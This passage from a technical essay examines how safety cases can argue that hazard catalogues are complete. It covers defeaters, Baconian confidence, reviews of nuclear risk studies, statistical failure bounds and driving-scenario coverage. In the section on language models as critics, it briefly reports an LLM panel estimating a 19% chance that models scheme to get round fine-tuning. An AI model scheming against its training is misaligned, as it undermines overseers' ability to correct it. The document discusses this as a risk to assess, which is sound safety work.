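The software for Assurance 2.0 treats a reasoning step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to having reviewers tick a box for each step they accept, because a defeater can record why a step is unsound. But a case nobody has examined can look the same as one that has survived a year of criticism. The software can keep refuted defeaters as commentary, and a reviewer of a hazard catalogue should ask to see them.

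### When no credible doubt remains

The standard for finishing a case in Assurance 2.0 is indefeasibility, a term from the philosophy of knowledge. A case is indefeasible when its developers have considered and countered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby allow some doubts to remain if the developers have identified them and are confident they would not change the decision.

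Suppose a team has answered all 40 doubts that anyone has raised about its catalogue. Indefeasibility also requires confidence about doubts that nobody has raised, and whether a team can achieve that depends on which doubts count as "credible". Anyone can object that an open world may contain a hazard nobody has thought of, and they will usually be right. If that doubt is credible, no team can finish. If it is not, the team needs a reason to dismiss it, and having answered 40 other doubts is not obviously one.

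The standard suits conventionally designed systems better than learned ones. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly have in mind systems such as flight controls, which their developers can understand almost completely, and they leave machine learning to separate publications. In the 2022 report, they warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons to trust a learned system after it has been built, because it lacks the structure and design that could provide them. A critic can study a flight controller's design to see where doubts might arise, but can't inspect a trained network's architecture and millions of parameters and see that, for example, pedestrians in unusual clothing need checking.

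### Nine doubts out of ten

In eliminative argumentation, the search for doubts becomes the main argument. Engineers try to refute the claim that the system is unsafe by removing every reason for believing it. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing scientific theories by refuting the reasons why they might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, adapted it to assurance cases and distinguished three kinds of defeater, which apply to a hazard list as follows:

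| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the claim that a hazard list omits nothing important |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | The list has no entry for data poisoning |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Two teams produced matching lists because both had read the same paper |
| Undermining | The evidence | The analysts never examined some cells that they marked as finished |

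If a team has identified n doubts and eliminated i of them, its confidence in the claim is i/n. Goodenough and colleagues call this a Baconian probability, following the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Simplifying the fraction would change its meaning, because 2/4 means that two doubts are still open and 1/2 means that only one is.

In their worked example, the claim is that none of a program's four blocks of code contains an "egregious" error, one that causes a failure every time the block runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks, which eliminates three of the four rebutting defeaters. The engineers have also eliminated the only undercutting defeater, but none of the three undermining ones, such as the possibility that the results come from an old version of the program. The total eliminated is 4/8.

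Goodenough and colleagues argue that ordinary probability gives less insight here. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an egregious error, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of such errors before any test and 99.9% likely after three of the four blocks pass. That small rise barely reflects the testing done, while the change from 0/4 to 3/4 clearly shows that three blocks have been tested and one has not.

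Suppose a team claims that its hazard list for a pedestrian detector omits nothing important. The members write down ten doubts about this claim and answer nine, so their score is 9/10. The score covers only the doubts they wrote down, so it does not justify 90% confidence in the claim. A perfectly informed critic could raise 11 doubts or 500, and the team's score would be the same.

The score can even move in the wrong direction. If the team works another week and finds ten more justified doubts, none yet answered, the score falls from 9/10 to 9/20, although the list is no worse and the team knows more about it. A less honest team could add 90 trivial doubts, answer them all and reach 99/100.

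Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, writing that the count should reflect how likely or important each doubt is and that scores for different arguments cannot be compared. The program in their example has only two possible paths through its four blocks. If the engineers argue that neither path contains an egregious error, the same test eliminates one of two rebutting defeaters, so the score is 1/2 instead of 3/4, though one doubt remains either way. The score also does not reflect how thoroughly the engineers have answered a doubt, so if 15,000 successful tests eliminate it, another 15,000 do not raise the score.

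It is also unclear how much confidence an answered doubt should add. Goodenough and colleagues hold that confidence grows with each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether eliminating a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to what it was before anyone raised the doubt. Much depends on where the doubt came from. Answering an objection is a real gain if it worried an independent expert, but not if the team invented it because it was easy to answer.

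### Doubts about the list of doubts

One possible defeater in the program example is "Not all basic blocks have been identified". An engineer can settle this doubt because a program's text is finite and software can list its blocks. The corresponding doubt about a hazard catalogue is that not all hazards have been identified, which is the completeness problem itself.

Diemert and colleagues put the difficulty clearly. Listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the subclaims fully support the top claim with the question of whether the engineers have identified all the doubts. For a catalogue, the argument runs like this:

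1. The catalogue includes every important hazard, because the team has answered every doubt on list D₁.
2. This is a good reason only if D₁ includes every important doubt about the catalogue.
3. The team believes that it does, because it has answered every doubt on D₂, a list of doubts about D₁.
4. This is a good reason only if D₂ includes every important doubt about D₁, and so on without end.

Bloomfield and colleagues compare a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system, and leave methods of searching for defeaters to a separate document. If the comparison holds, finding every doubt about an argument is as hard as finding every hazard in a system. Goodenough and colleagues write that engineers will never identify all potential defeaters, just as a hazard analysis is unlikely to identify all hazards.

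Diemert and colleagues consider an engineer who doubts that a list of ways a component can fail is complete. They suggest replying that experienced people compiled the list using a systematic method, and reporting the remaining doubt as a risk. This approach is honest and practical, but experienced people using systematic methods also produced the hazard lists whose omissions prompted the discussion.

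A defender can answer that the same regress threatens every belief about the world. Engineers have good grounds for trusting bridges even though nobody has listed every reason a bridge might collapse. On this view, a team needs evidence that its search would probably have found an important omission if there had been one, but it doesn't need a complete list of doubts.

This answer is much stronger, and a measure that Assurance 2.0 uses for evidence makes it precise. The measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Let K be the claim that the catalogue omits nothing important, and let E be the evidence that critics searched and found no important omission. If K is true, there was nothing to find, so E is certain as long as the critics raise no false alarms.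 If K is false and the critics had a probability d of finding an omission, E has probability 1 − d. The ratio is therefore

P(E | K) / P(E | ¬K) = 1 / (1 − d).

If the critics had a 90% chance of finding an important omission, the ratio is 10, and a reader who started with even odds that the catalogue was complete should now put the chance of such an omission at 1 in 11. If they had only a 10% chance, the ratio is about 1.1 and the reader should still put it at 47%. For a hazard that none of the critics could have thought of, the chance of finding it, d, is zero, so a fruitless search gives no evidence about whether the catalogue omits it.

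Estimating d takes a separate test, because the number of answered doubts does not reveal it. A team could remove ten entries from a copy of the catalogue and ask critics who have never seen the original to find the gaps. If the critics found nine of the ten, they would have earned some trust. The estimate would still be too favourable, because somebody had already thought of all ten removed entries, and the hazards that matter most here are ones nobody has listed.

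### Critics from outside

The obvious way to raise d is to choose better critics. Barrett and colleagues study safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They recommend that developers build the strongest case they can and that other people try to refute it, like defence and prosecution in court.

Their procedure has several rounds, and the team revises the safety case after each. Team members first look for weaknesses themselves, for instance by imagining that the case has failed and asking for the most likely reason. Colleagues who did not work on the case then check it for weaknesses, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One of the people involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no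 strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Critics with opposed motives help to correct the developers' bias, but not ignorance that both sides share. If neither the developers nor their critics had heard of electric scooters, even the most hostile review would not have mentioned them. A critic with unusual knowledge, such as an accident investigator or a wheelchair user, may therefore add more than another, more suspicious safety engineer.

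### Ready-made lists of doubts

Critics can also work from a taxonomy of defeaters. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) developed one in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments that included defeaters and kept six, from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. Many other papers contained parts of assurance cases but no defeaters. Two researchers independently labelled the defeaters, then merged overlapping labels into seven categories.

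| Category | Example of a doubt about a small drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The team infers that the battery is healthy because it has never had a fault |
| Context | Stronger wind than expected drains the battery |
| Validity of evidence | The training data for a wind model lack the wind patterns around tall buildings |
| Requirements | The diagnostics do not check the communications system |
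| Structure | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
| Adversary | Someone jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

The first six examples give an engineer something to check. The last, which Gohar and colleagues label "unknown unknowns", is no more help in a search than the catalogue entry "other sources of wrong output".

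Gohar and colleagues recognise that six safety arguments are a small basis for a general taxonomy. They also warn that relying on existing literature may reinforce known patterns and miss new risks, and that fixed categories may limit analysts' creativity. They applied the taxonomy to a safety case for a system that authorises drone flights, but have not tested whether it helps analysts find more defeaters. For now, it is most useful as a checklist that keeps reviewers from entirely overlooking, say, the quality of the evidence.

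The following year, the same group (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) drew on 46 papers in *Defeater Cards* to derive 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, such as who raised it, what assumptions lie behind it and what risk remains after any remedy. They built these into a form with the headings what, why, who, when, where and how. They then filled in one card for a drone and one for a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more from seven safety-critical systems.

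The drone card concerns a system that detects other aircraft by combining radar, optical sensors and radio position reports. The safety argument relied on the assumption that several sensors provide redundancy. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify the errors they share, and that this problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. A later reviewer would have learned much less from a one-line defeater such as "unless the sensors disagree". Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work".

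They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people omit, misclassify or select defeaters to make a case look robust. The team that raises 90 trivial doubts to reach 99/100 is doing this. Gohar and colleagues suggest countering it with formal completeness criteria, third-party assessment, and software that extracts defeaters from logs and failure histories. A completeness criterion for doubts would face the same unsolved problem as one for hazards. Failure histories are more promising because they contain problems that no analyst had to imagine, but they only cover problems that have already occurred. The two worked cards show that the form is usable, but without a user study there is no evidence yet that it leads people to find more doubts.

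### Language models as critics

A language model can raise objections to a safety case far faster than a committee. In the 2025 taxonomy paper, Gohar and colleagues discuss two 2024 studies that used models this way, including their own CoDefeater project. They consider the results promising but report that the models covered only some types of defeater, sometimes made things up and still needed human judgement. Models have improved greatly since then, so the limits on coverage may be out of date.

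A fallible model is better suited to proposing doubts than to most other safety work. If it produces a false doubt, an engineer wastes some time refuting it, whereas false test results could get a dangerous system approved. But in Assurance 2.0 every uninvestigated doubt leaves the top claim unsupported, so a model that produces 500 objections overnight could block a safety case for months. A team with too little time might refute doubts carelessly and dismiss useful ones along with the rest.

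Barrett and colleagues use a model to estimate how likely each known defeater is to be sustained. They gave 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini various professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and let them revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting website Metaculus. The team then asked the panel about eight defeaters to a safety case on cyberattacks. The estimates ranged from 19% for the defeater that models scheme to get round fine-tuning to 73% for the defeater that attackers' own data sets undermine the evaluation. The estimates varied little when the team repeated the process ten times.

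This consistency makes the procedure reproducible, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because fifty copies of one model share the same training whatever job titles they are given. The panel also assessed only defeaters that people had already written down, so it could help a team decide which known doubt to tackle first but could not show how many remained to be found.

### How much confidence is enough

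A team that cannot reach certainty needs a rule for when to stop, preferably one adopted before it knows the results. Diemert and colleagues write such rules into the argument. In their example of a small sorting program, code inspection and successful tests justify moderate confidence that the program has no defect, but high confidence requires a formal proof. The team cannot later decide that the tests were enough for high confidence.

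A similar rule for a hazard catalogue might let the team stop only after two outside groups had each searched for a month without finding a new defeater that held up. The team could not stop merely because the budget had run out, and a regulator could check whether it had followed the rule. Someone would still have to justify choosing two groups and one month.

In established industries, standards help determine how much assurance is enough. ISO 26262 for vehicle electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software set out how much rigour each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in 2025, so developers had to decide this for themselves.

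Barrett and colleagues also calculated how demanding a numerical threshold would be, using a seven-part fragment of a safety case in which every part must hold. If the parts are independent and each has probability p, confidence in the whole is p⁷, so 95% overall requires p ≈ 0.993. A more cautious method adds up the doubts without assuming independence and gives almost the same answer, since 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05 also makes p about 0.993. They expect such confidence to be extremely hard to achieve for any single part, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts.

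The same arithmetic applies to a catalogue of fourteen concerns. With the side-claim there are 15 parts, each of which needs about 99.7% confidence to give 95% overall. Suppose instead that the developers have dealt with all fourteen concerns perfectly but are only 80% confident that the list is complete. The argument then supports at most 80% confidence in its conclusion. The detector may be safer than the argument can show, but more work on the fourteen subclaims, such as those about brittleness or labels, cannot raise that limit.

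Calling the possibility of unlisted hazards a residual risk does not remove the difficulty, because Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess a risk before accepting it, usually by considering the harm's likelihood and severity. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody can do this convincingly for hazards unknown in advance. Monitoring the system after release may reveal some of them, but developers cannot be sure that a monitor will detect something they have never imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest placing more weight on resilience, so that the safety argument depends less on having foreseen what goes wrong.

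## The case for bounding the remaining risk instead

Engineers cannot assess a hazard that nobody has thought of, but they can sometimes measure how often all such hazards together cause failures. A test drive exposes a pedestrian detector to real streets, including any hazards there that the catalogue omits. If the detector makes no dangerous mistakes over a long enough distance, the omitted hazards cannot be causing many. The developers could then admit that their catalogue lacks hundreds of entries and still argue that the detector is safe enough, because their claim would be about the total failure rate.

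Bounding the remaining risk also changes which omissions count as serious. A thousand missing hazards that each cause a failure once in a trillion kilometres matter much less than one that causes a failure every week, although either omission would make a claim of completeness false.

### Incomplete fault trees for nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers had this argument in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of a core melt. Its analysts used fault trees together with event trees, which start from a mishap and branch according to whether each safety system works. They identified a small number of accident sequences as significant, out of far too many to analyse individually.

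The NRC then asked an independent group to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called it "conceptually impossible" for such trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They wrote that it matters more to show, with reasonable assurance, that the analysts have omitted only small contributions. They counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more, so the question became whether the omissions could double the risk.

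The group had some evidence on that question. In the three years since the study appeared, nobody had shown that a new sequence would double or triple its risk estimate. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years, which set a rough upper limit on the frequency of core melts. The study's estimate was less than a hundred times lower than that limit, so if the study had missed something large, warning signs might have begun to appear. Some members concluded that the missing sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that the true risk was far below the limit set by experience.

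Six months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The reactor lost feedwater, a valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had already ranked disturbances like the loss of feedwater, small leaks and human errors as important contributors to risk, but the NRC had not done enough about them. Lewis and colleagues had complained before the accident that the agency's priorities did not adequately reflect the study's findings.

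Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed including the missing scenarios in the calculation. They define risk as a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. They then add scenario N + 1, called "other", which contains everything not on the list. This makes the list logically complete in the same empty way as the catalogue entry "other sources of wrong output". But they go on to ask what probability the new category should have, and they count it as evidence that no "other" scenario has occurred so far.

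Suppose an analyst's initial opinion about the yearly frequency of "other" accidents is an exponential distribution with mean 1/b. After T years without such an accident, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence, gives a mean of 1/(b + T). After 300 years without one, an analyst who started at one accident in 100 years would revise the estimate to one in 400. An analyst who started at one in 10,000 would barely change it, to one in 10,300.

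The lack of accidents recorded under "other" is also weaker evidence than it looks. As Kaplan and Garrick explain, the count is zero because analysts would have added any such accident to the list. The count therefore returns to zero after every unexpected accident. To learn anything from it, analysts have to freeze the list on a certain date and count the later accidents that do not fit.

Later US guidance is more cautious about putting a number on the unknown. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2009) covers probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), the successors of the Reactor Safety Study. The 2017 revision, still current in August 2026, distinguishes known omissions from unknown ones. If a model leaves out earthquakes, for example, analysts can add them or do a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions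 to show that the omission contributes little risk. The NRC says that this works only for omissions known to exist, and relies on other methods, such as safety margins, for the rest. The 2009 version also mentions monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Nuclear practice is therefore a good precedent for giving up the claim of completeness, but a weaker one for replacing it with a single number.

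### A failure target and a duty to keep improving

Kläs and colleagues applied similar reasoning to learned components in 2021. They argue that a list of AI insufficiencies is most likely incomplete, so developers cannot base a safety case on having addressed each one. They propose two separate claims instead. One is that the component meets a numerical limit on dangerous failures, with a stated level of statistical confidence. The other is that the developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning they have taken every safety measure whose benefit justifies its cost.

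For the factory robot that gives way to people unless they signal otherwise, the numerical claim is that it detects a signal nobody gave in at most one of N cases. The developers might require a probability below 0.0001 that their tests confirm this claim when it is false. The one-in-N limit has to come from outside the test. It could come from a positive risk balance, which requires the new system to cause less harm than the people who now do the job. A stricter criterion, minimum endogenous mortality, allows no significant increase in the existing death rate.

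Neither claim is enough on its own. Kläs and colleagues cite a traffic-sign recogniser that got about one stop sign in 200 wrong. That may have been the best anyone could reasonably achieve, but a car using it would regularly ignore other drivers' right of way. A component can also meet its numerical limit while its developers neglect a cheap improvement. Kaplan and Garrick had already argued that any risk is unacceptable if someone could reduce it at small cost.

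Repeatedly measuring and improving a network during development supports the ALARP claim, but only tests on data the developers have not used before support the numerical claim. Kläs and colleagues expect critics to object that engineers know too little about which safety measures work and that the numerical targets rest on too little practical experience. They suggest answering these objections with data from operation.

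### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), already combines a search for hazards with a judgement about what the search has missed. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to shrink the class of unknown hazardous ones. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) report that the standard lists 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but gives no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. As a result, they write, manufacturers cannot tell when the residual risk is low enough for release. The standard also covers monitoring vehicles in the field, and ISO PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety measures for AI components during operation.

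Standards also differ on whether developers should add risks together. Under ISO 26262, as Koopman and Widen describe it, manufacturers usually check that no single identified hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and nothing explicitly requires them to calculate the total. But if each of 1,000 hazards carries a hundredth of the tolerable risk, together they add up to ten times the tolerable amount. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, defines safety by the risk of the whole vehicle and its supporting systems, and highly recommends adding up the individual risks. It leaves whoever writes the safety case to define how much risk is acceptable. A sum over listed hazards also omits the unlisted ones, unless it includes an allowance for them like the "other" category.

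### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a detector fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, developers can say with 95% confidence that the detector fails less than once in 1,000 trials. This bound covers every cause of failure that the trials could have triggered, whether or not it is in a catalogue.

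Higher confidence takes more trials. If N is 10,000 for the factory robot, 95% confidence requires about 30,000 trials without a false detection. Reducing the chance of wrongly confirming the claim to 0.0001 requires about 92,000, because the 3 in the bound 3/n becomes 9.2. A single failure raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so 47,000 trials with one failure support the same claim as 30,000 with none.

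Very low limits take a lot of testing to confirm. If a vehicle may have at most one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, its developers need to drive about 300 million kilometres without one to confirm that it meets the limit. Retraining the network can change its behaviour in any situation, so strictly the count starts again with each new version. Developers can reuse older results only if they argue separately that the new version is no worse.

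### Estimating the share of causes not yet seen

Once a test fleet has recorded many failures, its engineers can estimate how often the next one will have a cause they have not seen before. The Good-Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the statistician behind the evidence measure in Assurance 2.0, requires only two numbers. If n is the number of recorded failures and f₁ the number of causes that have occurred exactly once, the estimated probability that the next failure has a new cause is

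f₁ / n.

To derive it, let cause i account for a share pᵢ of all failures. The expected share belonging to causes that have not appeared in n failures is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The expected number of causes that have appeared exactly once is

n × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing the second expression by n gives almost exactly the first, with an exponent of n − 1 instead of n.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 2,000 failures and 30 causes have occurred only once. The estimated share of future failures with new causes is 30 / 2,000, or about 1.5%. If the fleet has one failure every 10,000 kilometres, it will have one with a new cause about every 670,000 kilometres. Chao's formula can't provide this rate because it estimates only how many hazards several lists have all missed. A catalogue could lack 500 hazards that together account for 1% of failures, or one that accounts for 20%.

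The estimate has no safety margin. It is zero when no cause has occurred exactly once, even though a cause responsible for up to about 3/n of failures could easily have gone unobserved by chance.

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide the causes. It is 100% if they describe each failure in so much detail that every one is unique, and zero if they record them all as "wrong output". A sensible rule is to count two failures as having the same cause if the same repair would prevent both, but engineers often don't know whether it would until they have tried it. So how finely a catalogue divides causes still matters after developers stop claiming that it is complete.

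### How many samples would reveal a rare category

The coupon-collector problem asks how many packets of picture cards someone must buy to complete a set when some cards are rarer than others. For a single card the answer is simple. If a category of traffic scenario has probability q, the number of independent samples needed to see it at least once with 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

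A category with a probability of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 samples. This is the clean-record formula solved for the number of samples, and it applies here because not seeing a category is the same kind of evidence as not seeing a failure.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use the problem to decide when a list of scenario types, such as "lane change" or "emergency braking", is long enough. They add an imaginary undiscovered type to the list, choose its probability and scale down the others so that the total is still 1. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. The required sample is the number of draws by which 95% of the runs have finished. If developers have collected more real scenarios than this without finding a new type, they can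 conclude that they have probably not missed a type as common as the imaginary one.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network, rather than experts, defined the categories by compressing three-second scenes, each with up to nine vehicles, and grouping similar ones. They trained three versions, which ended up using 64, 128 and 253 categories.

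| Set of known categories | New category with probability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (formula for the new category alone) | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| 15 invented highway types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 64 from drone recordings | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 from drone recordings | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 from drone recordings | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

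The 15 invented types come from Hauer and colleagues. All of them are common, so nearly all the waiting is for the new type, and the results should match the formula. The first two results do, but the third is 11% too high, probably because of the simulation.

In the drone study, the required sample for a new category with a probability of 1 in 1,000 rises from 3,853 to 35,773 as the number of categories grows. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that finer categories need more data, but the new category is no harder to find. The simulation takes longer because it runs until it has also found every rare category that the developers already know. Finding them all is useful if the developers want examples of each category for testing, but it doesn't show whether a category is missing.

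Whether the data pass still depends on the choice of categories. For a new category with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the training set's 9,841 scenes are enough with 64 categories but not with 128. Using more categories makes the scenes within each one more alike, which testers want, but Roßberg and colleagues say they have no reliable metric for choosing the best number.

Two features of the study further limit it as evidence of completeness. The team balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, which they are not on a real motorway, so the category probabilities do not describe ordinary driving. The network also assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, however poor the fit, so it would not identify a new kind of scene unless someone separately checked how far that scene was from the rest.

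The larger problem for perception is that the categories, like de Gelder and colleagues' motorway tags, describe only traffic. Engineers could therefore collect examples of every category and still have no evidence about glare, dirty lenses or unfamiliar signs.

### Samples that resemble the road

All three calculations assume the samples are independent. A camera can record 300,000 images in a few hours. But if they come from 100 drives, and the weather, streets and light are the same throughout each drive, they may provide little more information than 100 independent samples about hazards that depend on those conditions. With no failures, the bound is then about 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000.

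The samples must also represent the conditions of use. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe these conditions with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs that a component will receive in service. They combine this profile with evidence about how well a classifier withstands small changes in its input to estimate the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from the profile. If the profile is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. For example, a detector with a low failure rate in sunny suburbs may fail much more often in a snowy city centre.

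Someone who attaches an adversarial patch to a stop sign chooses the input deliberately rather than at random. Such patches may be absent from a billion kilometres of test driving and then appear at 50 junctions on the day somebody publishes a working design. A bound from ordinary driving therefore covers accidental failures but not deliberate attacks, which need their own analysis.

An average can also hide a group that the detector puts at much greater risk. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair and a detector misses every wheelchair user. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to its overall miss rate, so it could easily meet a limit of 0.5%. For similar reasons, Koopman and Widen argue that having a lower total risk than human drivers is not enough. They point out that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin,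 a small, disadvantaged district.

### Frequency without severity

A clean record bounds the likely frequency of failures but not the severity of the next one. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it can give a rare catastrophe the same score as a frequent minor loss. They prefer a curve that shows the probability of damage at or above each level. Their "other" category is hard to place on this curve, because years without an accident in that category are evidence about its frequency but provide no data for estimating its damage.

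Suppose one perception failure in 1,000 leads to a crash that kills many people, and the rest cause no more than hard braking. After 1,000 failures, there is still a 37% chance that none has been deadly. In that case, the engineers would know the failure rate quite precisely but have no direct evidence of the outcome that matters most. They can set a separate limit for severe failures, but these are rarer, so confirming that the vehicle meets it takes far more driving. They can also limit the damage, for example by reducing the vehicle's speed, which helps even if they never identify the cause of the failures.

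### Heavy tails and monitoring after release

Two vehicles could each fail once every 10,000 kilometres because of unlisted hazards, with a single hazard causing every failure in the first vehicle and 10,000 hazards each causing a failure once every 100 million kilometres in the second. A long test drive would give both vehicles the same failure rate and the same statistical bound.

The difference appears when engineers try to improve them. After a million kilometres, each vehicle has had about 100 failures. One repair removes the problem in the first vehicle, but nearly every failure in the second has a different cause, and repairing all 100 or so reduces its failure rate by only about 1%. When risk has a heavy tail like this, engineers keep finding and fixing real hazards through testing, but the total risk hardly changes.

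Heavy tails are a strong reason to give up on completeness, since no team could list 10,000 rare hazards in advance. The coupon-collector argument does not help much either, because ruling out common missing categories still leaves room for a large total from rare ones. For 95% confidence, it takes about 300,000 samples to see one category with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and about 760,000 to see all of them if there are 100. Even after that, there could be 10,000 more categories with a probability of one in a million each, which together would make up 1% of all scenarios.

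The Good-Turing estimate works better in this case. In the first vehicle, no cause has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero. In the second, about 99 of the 100 failures have causes seen only once, so the estimate is about 99%, which tells the engineers that repairing one cause at a time will not be enough. They could add a different type of sensor, lower the speed or restrict the operating domain. Any of these may reduce many rare risks at once.

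The usual reply to heavy tails is that developers need not know everything at release, because monitoring in the field keeps updating the estimate. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year covers 50 million in total. Even with no serious failures, the fleet would take six years to confirm a limit of one per 100 million kilometres. If the true rate is ten times the limit, the first serious failure will come after about ten weeks on average. Monitoring can expose a badly wrong estimate fairly quickly, but other road users bear the risk in the meantime.

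Developers can learn faster if they also count near misses. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission released a study in 1982 that screened 19,400 event reports from American reactors for 1969 to 1979. It examined 529 events in detail and identified 169 as precursors of a possible severe accident. Three Mile Island ranked first, and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant ranked second. Vehicle makers could study sudden braking or disagreements between sensors in the same way. But a fleet can have many near misses that nobody counts, because a detector that misses a pedestrian who steps back in time may leave no trace in the vehicle's records.

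The update is less certain when the world changes. When a new type of vehicle comes into use, years of clean driving before its arrival provide little evidence about how the detector will handle it. Developers can reduce this problem by counting only recent driving, but that makes n smaller and the bound weaker.

### What engineers still need the catalogue for

Engineers can't tell from a failure rate what to repair, because a missed pedestrian can result from wrong labels, a low sun or a lack of training images with umbrellas. Developers also need a list of hazards to support the ALARP claim, because they can't show that they have taken every worthwhile measure unless they know which dangers exist. Lewis and colleagues recommended using fault trees and event trees even where data were too scarce for reliable probabilities, because the trees still show how accidents can develop.

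Dong and colleagues, who argue for statistical claims, keep the older methods for the same reason. They use HAZOP to identify hazards, and quantitative fault trees to work out how often a learned component can fail while the whole system still meets its safety target. Without these methods, a measured rate of misclassification would not show how much danger the errors cause, because an error may be harmless, such as mistaking one type of lorry for another, or dangerous, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow.

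A catalogue also greatly reduces the number of encounters needed for statistical testing of the hazards it contains. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 wheelchair users takes about 3,000 encounters with them and no misses. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, it would take about three million random encounters with pedestrians to include that many. Engineers who have "wheelchair users" on their list can arrange the 3,000 encounters directly.

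## Whether human terms can describe what makes a perception network fail

Engineers can arrange 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users only because people can recognise wheelchair users and go looking for them. A perception network takes numbers as input, such as a grid of pixel values from a camera or a point cloud, which is the set of distance measurements from a laser scanner (LiDAR). If a network fails because of a pattern in those numbers that matches no human concept, nobody can enter the pattern in a catalogue or plan a test for it.

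Two of the arguments for completeness work only if failures that human terms cannot describe are rare. The parameters of CV-HAZOP, such as transparency and texture, and the attributes in an ODD specification are all words for things people notice. A measured failure rate also includes misses that nobody can explain. An engineer who believes that most failures have a human description therefore has good reason to keep extending the list, while one who doubts it has more reason to spend the money on test driving and extra sensors.

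### One description, many images

Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two probability distributions. Engineers plan with one that describes the ODD in terms of a set W of properties of the world, such as weather, road features and traffic participants. The network learns from the other, which describes the data that a sensor produces given those properties.

Abrecht and colleagues argue against a complete description on two grounds. First, a description of a junction can list its lanes, signs and traffic, and for a camera also the lighting and the colour and texture of every object. Each addition multiplies the possible combinations, which are practically infinite at the level of pixels, so the description has to stop at some coarser level. Second, they consider it practically impossible to determine the set of all relevant properties W, so engineers cannot be sure that they stopped at the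 right level.

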